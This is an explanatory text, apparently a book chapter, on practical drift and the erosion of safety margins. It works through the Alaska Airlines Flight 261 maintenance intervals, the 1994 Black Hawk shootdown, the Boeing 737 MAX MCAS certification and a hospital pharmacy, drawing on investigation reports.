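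To support the longer C-check interval in 1996, the airline gave the FAA a study of the unscheduled repairs on five of its about forty MD-80s. The study identified two other lubrication tasks that the airline should not postpone, but nobody considered the end-play check separately. The airline relied on the manufacturer's latest recommendation for the greasing interval.

The manufacturer's recommended interval had also lengthened over the years. In 1964 Douglas specified greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 hours, and its first maintenance planning documents allowed 600 to 900. The 1996 figure of 3,600 hours came from an industry committee with an FAA chairman, which had lengthened the interval for all the C-check tasks together without analysing each one. The committee did not consider the earlier recommendation, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the new one.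 In 1984 and 1991, after cases of rapid wear, the manufacturer had written to airlines urging them to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department had received the 1991 letter. Five years later, the airline was greasing more often than the manufacturer then recommended, but was leaving more than four times as long between greasings as the letter advised.

The FAA compared each proposal with the current interval or the current recommendation, and the process did not require anyone to compare it with the original design. From 1995 the airline could also lengthen most check intervals by up to 10 per cent without FAA approval. Such a rule limits each increase but not the total, since eight increases of 10 per cent more than double an interval. But some of Alaska's changes were large enough for a regulator to question without looking at earlier ones. The greasing interval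 doubled in 1988 and grew by 59 per cent in 1996. The FAA was also poorly placed to notice the effects of the longer intervals. Its former principal inspector for the airline testified that after a change of oversight system in 1998, "nobody was out there looking at the carrier".

### The wear between checks

On 27 September 1997 a mechanic and an inspector measured the end play on the aircraft that later crashed and found 40 thousandths of an inch, exactly the limit. The inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut, and later pointed out that the next check was two years away. The airline had no spare in stock and never ordered one. On 30 September a lead mechanic crossed out the instruction because the reading was within limits, and ordered a second measurement. Five readings gave 33 thousandths, and the aircraft went back into service.

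It flew another 8,885 hours before the crash. At the normal rate of about 1 thousandth per 1,000 hours, the end play should have grown to:

33 + (1 × 8.885) ≈ 42 thousandths

The NTSB assumed in its calculations that the threads had sheared off at 133 thousandths. The average rate since the check was therefore:

(133 − 33) ÷ 8.885 ≈ 11.3 thousandths per 1,000 hours

The NTSB gives this rate as 12. Applying both rates to the different check intervals gives these figures, in thousandths of an inch:

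| Hours after the 1997 check | At the normal rate | At the rate found after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | 34 | 40 (the replacement limit) |
| 5,000 (Alaska's interval in 1985) | 38 | 89 |
| 7,000 (manufacturer's interval) | 40 | 112 |
| 8,885 (the crash) | 42 | 133 |
| 9,550 (Alaska's interval from 1996) | 43 | Threads already gone |

Even with normal wear, the nut would have passed the limit before its next check. That alone was not dangerous, according to a Boeing engineer's testimony that an assembly with 80 thousandths of an inch of end play was still five times stronger than its maximum design loads. At the higher wear rate, the nut passed the limit after about two months of flying. The wear may not have been steady, so the middle rows of the table are rough estimates. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that a check at the manufacturer's interval, due more than 1,600 hours before the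 crash, could have revealed the excessive wear.

The nut's earlier wear gave little warning of such a rate. Over its first 17,699 hours, it had worn by about 1.3 to 1.7 thousandths of an inch per 1,000 hours, depending on how tight it was when new. The 1997 readings were also uncertain. The NTSB found that checks on the aircraft could be wrong by up to 30 thousandths in either direction, and that a pulling tool Alaska had made itself could give readings up to 5 thousandths too low. In its submission to the investigation, the airline maintained that the tool was a genuine Douglas one.

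### Why the two extensions multiplied each other

The wear between two checks is the wear rate times the hours flown. Greasing less often made a high wear rate more likely, and checking less often let it continue for longer.

The nuts on most of the fleet wore normally on the eight-month schedule of 1996, so the NTSB inferred that a proper greasing lasted eight months, or about 2,550 hours. Mechanics could have missed four greasings in a row on the 500-hour schedule of 1987 before the nut was likely to run dry, but a single missed greasing put it at risk on the eight-month schedule.

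Laboratory tests found that unlubricated metal wore about ten times as fast as greased metal, which would mean about 10 thousandths of an inch per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a nut that just passed its check, with 40 thousandths of end play, and then ran dry would reach 90 thousandths after 5,000 hours, the check interval of 1985. That is just below the roughly 93 thousandths at which the threads start to bend, according to the NTSB's stress study. After 9,550 hours, the nut would reach about 136 thousandths, more than the 133 assumed for Flight 261 when its threads sheared.

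Inspections at the original interval could thus have caught the wear even on a nut that nobody greased, but only just, and only if the measurement was accurate. With the longer interval, inspection no longer protected against a complete failure to grease the nut. John Goglia, an NTSB board member, criticised the airline for lengthening the greasing and inspection intervals at the same time, when standard practice is to monitor more closely as risk rises.

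### The cause and the disputes over it

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the head of the FAA, gives the probable cause as a loss of pitch control after the nut's threads failed. The threads had worn excessively because the airline did not lubricate them enough. The contributing factors were the two extended intervals, the FAA's approval of both, and the lack of a fail-safe mechanism in the design. The damaged threads jammed the tailplane during the climb. The pilots kept control for more than two hours, but when they ran the motor again, the jam broke and the aircraft dived. They recovered, but the remaining parts gave way about ten minutes later.

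There is strong evidence that the screw was poorly lubricated. Investigators found no effective grease on its working part, and a dry, clay-like residue in the passage through which mechanics pump grease into the nut. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimated four and a half. Some airline representatives said they had seen or felt something like grease on the screw after it was recovered from the sea. The NTSB replied that seawater, fuel or hydraulic fluid could have made the screw shine, and that other parts of the wreck had kept their grease.

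The FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS* puts more weight on the blocked passage than the NTSB did. If the passage was already blocked, a mechanic could have pumped grease into the fitting and still left the nut dry. The NTSB treated the residue as old grease that nobody had replaced.

The contribution of the longer greasing interval is harder to establish. All 34 of the airline's MD-80s were on the same schedule, but only three had abnormal wear. The schedule alone therefore did not wear out the nut, but it left less margin for bad maintenance work.

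The NTSB also considered whether the type of grease was a cause. In December 1997 the airline had switched to Aeroshell 33 without several signatures that its own procedures required. McDonnell Douglas had said it could not yet verify how the grease would perform. The NTSB criticised the decision but ruled out the grease as a cause, because test samples wore less with it than with the old grease and most of the fleet had used it without trouble.

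Boeing argued that the nut had a backup because it had two separate spiral threads, and its engineers regarded the loss of both as a multiple failure. But both threads carry the load on every flight and wear together, so the NTSB concluded that the second gave no protection against wear. An FAA engineer testified that the safety analysis had not considered wear as a way for the part to fail. Although the board named the design as a contributing factor, all four members endorsed Goglia's statement that "This was not a design accident." He feared that a fail-safe device would make people less careful about maintenance, much as Rasmussen expected people to use up the safety gained from better equipment. That is a reason to keep up maintenance after adding such a device, but a weak reason to leave the device out.

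### What would have justified a longer interval

Airlines normally adjust maintenance intervals to suit their operations, as the FAA points out, and some tasks can safely wait longer. For critical parts, the NTSB wanted each interval to take account of the designers' assumptions, rest on technical data, and leave a margin for work that mechanics miss or do badly. Alaska's study of five aircraft did not do this for the end-play check. An absence of recorded problems is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the shuttle, and before the crash airlines did not have to record end play that was within limits. A small sample can also miss a rare fault. If five aircraft were drawn at random from the 34, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of missing all three that had abnormal wear.

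The airline could have recorded every reading and calculated a wear rate for each jackscrew. It could then have tried the longer greasing interval on a few aircraft while measuring their wear more often. The interval should be based on the fastest plausible wear, because the aircraft most likely to fail can't be identified from an average.

Airframe inspections are usually scheduled to give at least two chances of finding a crack before it causes a failure, and the NTSB wanted the same for wear in the nut. A nut that just passes its check can wear another 53 thousandths of an inch before its threads start to bend, at 93 thousandths. At the fastest rate Douglas had reported in 1967, 7.3 thousandths per 1,000 hours, this would take about 7,300 hours. Two chances would require a check about every 3,600 hours, the interval Douglas first recommended. The bending figure comes from work done after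 the crash, but the airline could have asked the manufacturer for such a study before extending the interval.

In February 2000 Hawaiian Airlines removed a jackscrew nut that had worn at 14.7 thousandths of an inch per 1,000 flight hours because there was blasting grit in the grease. At that rate, inspectors would have to check a nut about every 1,800 flight hours to have two chances to detect the wear before the nut failed. After the crash, the FAA ordered checks every 2,000 flight hours, and the NTSB warned that even this interval might be too long.

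## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: local practice replaces written procedure

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was monitoring the area at the time. Over about the previous three years, several military units there had changed how they worked, and each knew only some of what the others had changed. Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals, by contrast, were in its maintenance programme, where the regulator could read them.

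All of them belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which a US-led coalition had set up in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Fighters from Incirlik, in Turkey, patrolled this no-fly zone, while Black Hawks from Diyarbakir, also in Turkey, carried people and supplies to an army post at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. Crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

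### The shootdown

That morning the helicopters were taking American, British, French and Turkish officers to meet Kurdish leaders. They entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they took off again, and the pilots told the AWACS crew they were flying from "Whiskey" (Zakhu) to "Lima" (Irbil, a town much deeper in the zone). The helicopters' signals faded from the AWACS's screens as they flew in among the mountains.

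The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters first entered. Their job was to search the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else came in. Within two minutes the lead pilot's radar showed a low, slow contact. He sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but got no lasting friendly reply. When he reported the contact, an AWACS controller answered "Clean there", meaning he saw nothing. Three minutes later the controller answered "Hits there", meaning he now had a radar return. "Paint there" would have meant a friendly aircraft.

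The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 mph (800 km/h), about 1,000 feet (300 m) to one side, and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman later testified that his reply, "Tally two", meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, about seven minutes after the first radar contact. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots had never trained on pictures of Black Hawks with the tanks. Investigators later had other pilots repeat the pass, and those pilots could not identify a Black Hawk or see any of the six American flags painted on it.

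### How practice had moved away from the rules

The coalition had foreseen this danger and written rules to prevent it. Leveson reconstructs the rules and the actual practice from the official investigation, GAO's review and two books:

| Written rule | Practice by April 1994 | Why it made sense locally | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the zone until fighters have searched it | Helicopters often flew to Zakhu first | The post needed frequent flights | F-15 pilots |
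| Aircraft switch to the zone's radio frequency on entry | Helicopters stayed on the en-route frequency | Most lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios | Staff who wrote the fighters' radio instructions |
| Aircraft switch to the zone's identification code on entry | Helicopters kept the code for outside the zone | Their copy of the orders gave only one code | Helicopter pilots, who had never heard of the second code |
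| The AWACS's en-route controller hands each aircraft over to its zone controller | The en-route controller kept the helicopters and did not follow them closely | Two handovers within minutes seemed wasteful | Helicopter pilots and the operation's commander, who thought the AWACS was tracking each flight |
| The daily orders give each flight's times | Helicopter times appeared "as required" | Army crews often learned their destinations only at Zakhu | The commander, who thought every squadron received the times separately |

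The helicopters' early entry was officially permitted. A policy letter of September 1993 let them fly in a security zone around Zakhu without fighters or an AWACS, and required an AWACS only for flights beyond it. The helicopters complied with the letter on 14 April, but the rulebook that the F-15 pilots used still barred anyone from entering before them.

The radio practice was also a deliberate decision. The operation's commander testified that his staff had described it to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the anti-jamming mode that fighters used in the zone. The fighters' instructions told them to turn this mode off when certain aircraft were flying, but the Black Hawk was missing from the list. The source for this explanation is Joan Piper, a victim's mother who attended the hearings and wrote one of the two books. Leveson points out that the official report omits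 it. Without it, the helicopter pilots seem simply to have forgotten to change frequency.

Someone on the air staff introduced the second identification code about two years before the shootdown. The printed orders at Incirlik included the change, but the electronic version sent to the Army did not. For months, AWACS crews saw the helicopters using the wrong code and did not correct them. The official investigation blamed the wrong code for one of the missing replies to the F-15s' queries, but GAO disagreed. At the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have shown a reply whatever the code, and the AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters at the time. Nobody has established why the F-15s did not receive them.

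Keeping the helicopters with the en-route controller worked as long as they flew only a few miles into the zone. On 14 April they went much further. The en-route controller thought they were still near the edge, and he did not know what place the code name "Lima" referred to. He found the list of codes only after the shootdown. The zone controller, on his first tour in Iraq, did not know that the helicopters were there.

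The planners had expected practice to drift from what crews learned in training, so instructors flew with each new AWACS crew on its first mission. But the instructors' job was to explain current practice, so they passed the drift on to new crews. One crew member testified that an instructor had said of the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." During the shootdown, one instructor was on a break and the other was asleep.

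The commander was misled even though he had seen the operation first-hand. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times, heard their pilots report positions by code name, and concluded that the AWACS was tracking them. He also flew with an F-16 squadron that often flew low and, to avoid collisions, collected the helicopters' times itself and included them in its briefings. The F-15 squadron across the street, which normally flew high, did not collect them.

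### Snook's theory of practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had himself been a victim of friendly fire. In his book *Friendly Fire* he explains the accident by practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The theory depends on how tightly units are coupled, meaning how quickly and directly one unit's actions affect another's. It has four stages:

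1. Planners write rules before the operation begins. They prepare for the worst case, so the rules demand tight coordination between all the units.
2. In everyday operation the units rarely affect one another. Many of the rules take time and bring no visible benefit.
3. Each unit adapts its practice to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the practice instead of the rule.
4. An unusual situation suddenly makes the units depend on one another. Each follows its own practice but assumes that the others are following the original rules.

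In northern Iraq, fighters were supposed to stay above 10,000 feet (3,000 m) and helicopters below 400 feet (120 m), so they could usually ignore each other. On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone just as the F-15s began their search, and the F-15s came down to look at them. The fighter pilots assumed that no friendly aircraft had entered before them. The helicopter pilots assumed that the AWACS was tracking them. The air commander's representative aboard the AWACS assumed that the fighter pilots would ask him before firing. All three assumptions would have been correct if everyone had followed the written rules.

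The shootdown adds to Rasmussen's picture of a single operating point moving towards a boundary, because the danger came from the combination of the units' practices, each of which could be safe on its own. An inspector who studied only the helicopter flights, or only the fighters, could have missed it.

Snook derived the theory from this accident, so the accident can't also be used to test it. Some of the facts also fit the third stage poorly. The AWACS crews' habit of keeping the helicopters with one controller is a clear case of local adaptation. But staff officers had approved the early entry and the radio practice, and the Army pilots used the old identification code because their orders still specified it. In those cases the written rules had become inconsistent. The fourth stage fits better, since it requires only that each group was wrong about what the others were doing.

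### Leveson's reanalysis

Leveson treats the shootdown as a failure of control at every level, from the pilots up to the operation's headquarters. For each level, she asks what people had to do to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft, and why their instructions, information or understanding were not good enough. She attributes much of the failure to what she calls asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and nobody adjusts the others. In September 1991, for example, the coalition withdrew many of its ground troops and added aircraft. It eliminated the post that linked the Army's helicopters with the air staff, put nothing in its place, and never updated the operations plan.

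Leveson agrees with Snook that practice had drifted, but gives less weight to what happened inside the AWACS. Snook stresses that its crew had never trained as a team. He also points to a broken radar console, which made the en-route controller move away from his usual seat beside the zone controller. Leveson replies that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, and that the en-route controller could not have passed on the helicopters' position because he did not know it. Experienced controllers and instructors were also confused about who was responsible for helicopters, so she blames the managers above them for never making this clear. Her argument about the console is convincing, although sitting together might still have led one controller to mention the helicopters to the other.

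In their books, Snook and Piper disagree about whether there was a written rule to drift from. Snook found no explicit written procedure for controlling helicopters. Piper quotes an AWACS manual that required crews to record the position of a helicopter in Iraq every two minutes. On Snook's account, the controllers were improvising without instructions, while on Piper's they had stopped using a safeguard designed for aircraft that often disappear from radar. The published parts of the official report do not settle the question.

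Leveson thinks commanders can control this kind of drift by recording the assumptions behind each safeguard, checking those assumptions before making a change, and auditing what people actually do. Helicopter pilots testified that they had complained in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. They asked urgently for a way to talk to the fighters, but got compatible radios only after the accident.

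An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled only one, the AWACS's senior director, who was acquitted. Several others, including both pilots, received reprimands. Punishing individuals could do little to fix the conflict between two sets of orders.

### Would stricter compliance have prevented it?

The strongest case for compliance comes from a rule the F-15 pilots broke, which required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the air commander's representative on the AWACS. Officers told GAO that the rule was meant to slow engagements so that headquarters could check. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the representative on duty when he told them to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told the F-15 detachment that the representative's word was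 final.

On 14 April the pilots did not contact him. He overheard their calls to the controllers but thought "engaged" meant they were going down for a closer look. There was no emergency. The mission director said the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Some officers thought the pilots had hurried because rival F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later.

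GAO nevertheless found it difficult to predict whether a direct report would have changed the outcome. The representative believed that the Black Hawks had landed near Zakhu, and he could not read the symbols on his radar screen. But a report would probably have gained time, and the AWACS was already receiving friendly signals from the helicopters. The wingman later acknowledged that time for a second, slower pass would also have helped.

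Following some of the other rules would have caused problems. Waiting for the fighters' search would have prevented this encounter, but it could also have delayed the helicopters' medical evacuations, because the fighters flew for only six to eight hours a day, at random times. Switching to the zone's frequency might have made the helicopter pilots lose contact with the AWACS, and they still could not have heard the fighters in anti-jamming mode. That rule could work only if somebody also corrected the fighters' instructions.

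After the accident, commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily orders and required AWACS crews to broadcast helicopter positions to all aircraft, so fighter pilots no longer had to assume that the zone was empty. Commanders also required helicopter pilots who could not reach the AWACS by radio to climb until they could. The pilots had been flying low in the valleys partly to hide from Iraqi air defences. Climbing reduced the danger from their own side but exposed them more to those defences, so on a quiet day a crew would again have a sensible reason to stay low.

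## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that was easy to change

Much of the flexibility in the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017, was in its software, whereas in northern Iraq it was in rules and working practices. During development, Boeing gave one flight-control function a second use and let it move the tailplane about four times as far, but did not fully repeat the safety analysis. That function was central to two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

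### The curse of flexibility

Leveson argues in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that complicated software is as easy to write as simple software, and probably easier, because no physical limits hold programmers back. It is also hard to tell when adding one more function will make it impossible to be confident that the program is correct.

Testing can't cover every state a program can be in, because the number of states grows much faster than the program. Ten independent on/off conditions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system carried by nearly all airliners, had about 10⁴⁰ states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 10³¹ seconds, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Testers can group states that ought to behave alike and try one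 from each group, but they are likely to put a state in the wrong group if it involves an interaction nobody foresaw.

Even a program without coding errors can be dangerous. In her 2011 book, Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements, the description of what the software is supposed to do. In one case, a test pilot in an F-16 commanded the landing gear to retract while the aircraft was on the runway, and the computer retracted it. Nobody had specified that the software should first check whether the aircraft was in the air. Leveson also cites a study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from wrong requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. Two spacecraft are a small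 sample, but the finding supports her conclusion that making software more reliable does little to make it safer. Dobbe (2022) applies this conclusion to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

An early example of the curse is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from the earlier machines. The manufacturer's safety analysis did not cover programming errors. Kroll and colleagues say that overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount the first incidents. The Therac-25 did have coding errors, so it fits Leveson's generalisation imperfectly. But similar errors had done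 no harm on an earlier model, because its interlocks prevented overdoses.

### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing chose to modify the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The existing engines hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground. The new ones were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

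The problem first appeared in a tight, fast turn that manufacturers must demonstrate for certification. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, although the rules require a smooth force. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the tailplane.

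The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what happened next from internal emails, documents and interviews. The first version of MCAS could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the angle of attack and the G-force (the load a tight turn puts on an aircraft) were both high. Airline pilots hardly ever fly in such conditions.

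In November 2012 Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator. One pilot, helped by a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure expected to kill several people. An engineer asked whether to rate the failure as catastrophic, or to assume that pilots who knew about the system would react quickly enough and rate it as hazardous, and Boeing chose the lower rating.

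The lower rating allowed Boeing to take the angle of attack from one sensor at a time, although every 737 MAX carries two. The higher rating would have required a second source of data, because FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The decision to rely on one sensor therefore depended on an estimate of how fast pilots would react.

### How it grew

Test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved extending MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on a slow aircraft's tail, so the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without high G-force, so Boeing also removed the requirement for high G-force, which meant that a false reading from one sensor could now set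 off MCAS in ordinary flight.

Boeing planned to test the new stall handling with FAA pilots, first in a simulator and then in the air. It looked less thoroughly at what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed, and had not identified the possible effects on the crew's workload. Boeing revised its internal description of MCAS six times between 2015 and 2018, and each revision repeated the 2012 finding about the slow pilot in nearly the same words. The House committee found no sign that anyone had passed that finding to the FAA.

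About three hours after the meeting of 30 March, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which fairly described the first version but not the one managers had approved that morning. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. As a result, the FAA board that set training requirements could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Removing MCAS from the manual also undermined the hazard rating, which relied on pilots recognising the problem quickly.

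In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the tailplane. After a pilot corrected the tailplane, MCAS paused for about five seconds and then moved it again if the sensor reading was still high. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the tailplane far out of position. Another engineer wrongly told colleagues that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty.

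Engineers and pilots met on 22 June to settle the matter. They raised the angle at which MCAS would act, decided that crews could handle a faulty sensor with familiar techniques, and saw no need for more flight tests. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its staff had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one but had not recorded their reasons in the formal certification documents. Two uncorrected activations could move the tailplane by 5 degrees, more than eight times the limit in the first version of MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the design, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS could activate repeatedly or that it relied on one sensor.

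### Certification in pieces

The certification process also gave Boeing a lot of flexibility. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and the areas they affect, meet the applicable rules, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and parts of its design only had to meet rules from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how they interacted with the crew. A similar weakness had let Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals grow, because the FAA judged each extension mainly against the previous one.

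Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small change. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX with at most 16 hours of "Level B" training, such as lessons on a computer, and no time in a simulator. At a meeting in May 2013, employees worried that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing's database contained a complaint that "every new buzzword" brought costs for the company and the airlines. The team decided to keep using the name MCAS internally, but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the tailplane. The description was technically correct, and a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

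The FAA had delegated much of the work to such employees. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA at first kept the approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it handed over one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. FAA staff wrote or reviewed 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

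Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that it does not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The office that oversaw Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and information about MCAS had gone to separate groups that did not combine it. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

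### Pilots as the last protection

On both flights that crashed, a sensor wrongly indicated a high angle of attack. Such faults were foreseeable. CNN found at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a "runaway", a known fault in which the motor keeps moving the tailplane towards its limit. It expected them to switch off the motor within four seconds. A runaway does not usually come with several other alarms, but on the Lion Air flight the false reading that activated MCAS also made the control column shake as a stall warning and corrupted the displayed speed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and these alarms together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to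 support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. In a simulator, the investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. They found that the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions also contributed to the crash.

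The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely. This was a near miss, but the aircraft went back into service the next day. The NTSB compared that flight with the two that crashed and found that the three crews had each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor but could not turn the tailplane back by hand at high speed. MCAS activated four times on their flight.

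### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The FAA (2021) put reliance on one sensor and repeated commands first in its list of safety issues. Boeing had already avoided both in an earlier version of MCAS, on the KC-46 military tanker:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time | Two; MCAS switches off if they disagree |
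| Number of activations | One | Repeated while the reading stays high | One each time the angle becomes high |
| Strength | Limited, so pilots can counter it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than pilots can counter with the column |

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had told regulators that the tanker's success was enough evidence for using MCAS on the MAX. Boeing did not account for the differences in the table. As with the Therac-25, the manufacturer reused a design without all of its original protections.

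Pilots must now train in a simulator before they fly the MAX. An independent team of safety, systems and flight-test specialists evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates the review of a safety assessment.

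In 2019 the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. This may be a good use of inspectors' time, since they can spend more of it on the production line. But Cook and Rasmussen describe how limits creep outwards in quiet periods, which is a reason to keep checking whether the arrangement still works.

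### Drift, design error or concealment?

The MAX is only partly a case of drift. NASA's engineers became used to damage because shuttles kept returning safely, but Boeing made its main decisions about MCAS before the MAX had carried a passenger, so no record of safe flights could reassure anyone. Boeing also made the most dangerous change in one step, in March 2016, and reliance on a single sensor was a weakness of the design from the start.

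Sources disagree on whether this weakness broke the rules. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), it did, but the FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's information and no violations. The disagreement depends largely on the hazard rating, because the ban on single failures applies to catastrophic ones. Boeing rated the hazard one level lower, and the evidence for that rating was weak from the beginning, since one of its own test pilots had reacted too slowly.

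Some evidence also points to concealment. The notes of the 2013 meeting show that employees chose their wording to avoid scrutiny and cost. In a January 2021 agreement to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. However, a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, called it "new", and disclosed its extension to low speeds. FAA staff observed the extended version during flight tests.

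The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had intended to deceive pilots or had shown poor judgement. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan". There is strong evidence that Boeing played down MCAS, but much weaker evidence that its leaders knew how dangerous it was and hid this, as Teal did not know the basic facts about the design he approved.

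Drift describes the safety analysis better than the aircraft. MCAS gained a second use, a larger movement and a simpler trigger, and was then removed from the manual, while the analysis still relied largely on assumptions from 2012. Each decision saved money or solved a real handling problem, as in Rasmussen's model, and the people making the decisions compared each new version with the last one.

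Leveson recommends that engineers evaluate every software change for its effect on safety, usually with someone responsible for safety on the board that approves changes. Engineers doing such a review in March 2016 would have had to ask what MCAS would do if its one sensor gave a wrong reading. A Boeing engineer had already asked this in an email in December 2015.

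## A hospital pharmacy: when adaptation keeps a system safe

Researchers studied the *Herald*, the shuttles, Flight 261, the Black Hawks and the 737 MAX because people had died. *Resilience and Precarious Success* (2015), by the emergency physicians Mary Patterson and Robert Wears, instead describes a children's hospital pharmacy that had gone for some time without a serious adverse event. The pharmacist was constantly changing how he worked, as people do in Rasmussen's model of migration, but his changes were keeping patients safe.

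### The pharmacist's adaptations

The pharmacy supplied chemotherapy and other high-risk medicines to children with cancer, sickle cell disease and autoimmune disorders. Patterson and Wears spent a day observing the work and interviewed staff. They chose this pharmacy because a minor error had already made its staff examine how they worked.

One expert pharmacist made up each child's doses individually, with very little help. Outpatient treatments had become more complex, more of the drugs needed special preparation, and he had less leeway over when each dose had to be ready. The hospital had not added resources to match.

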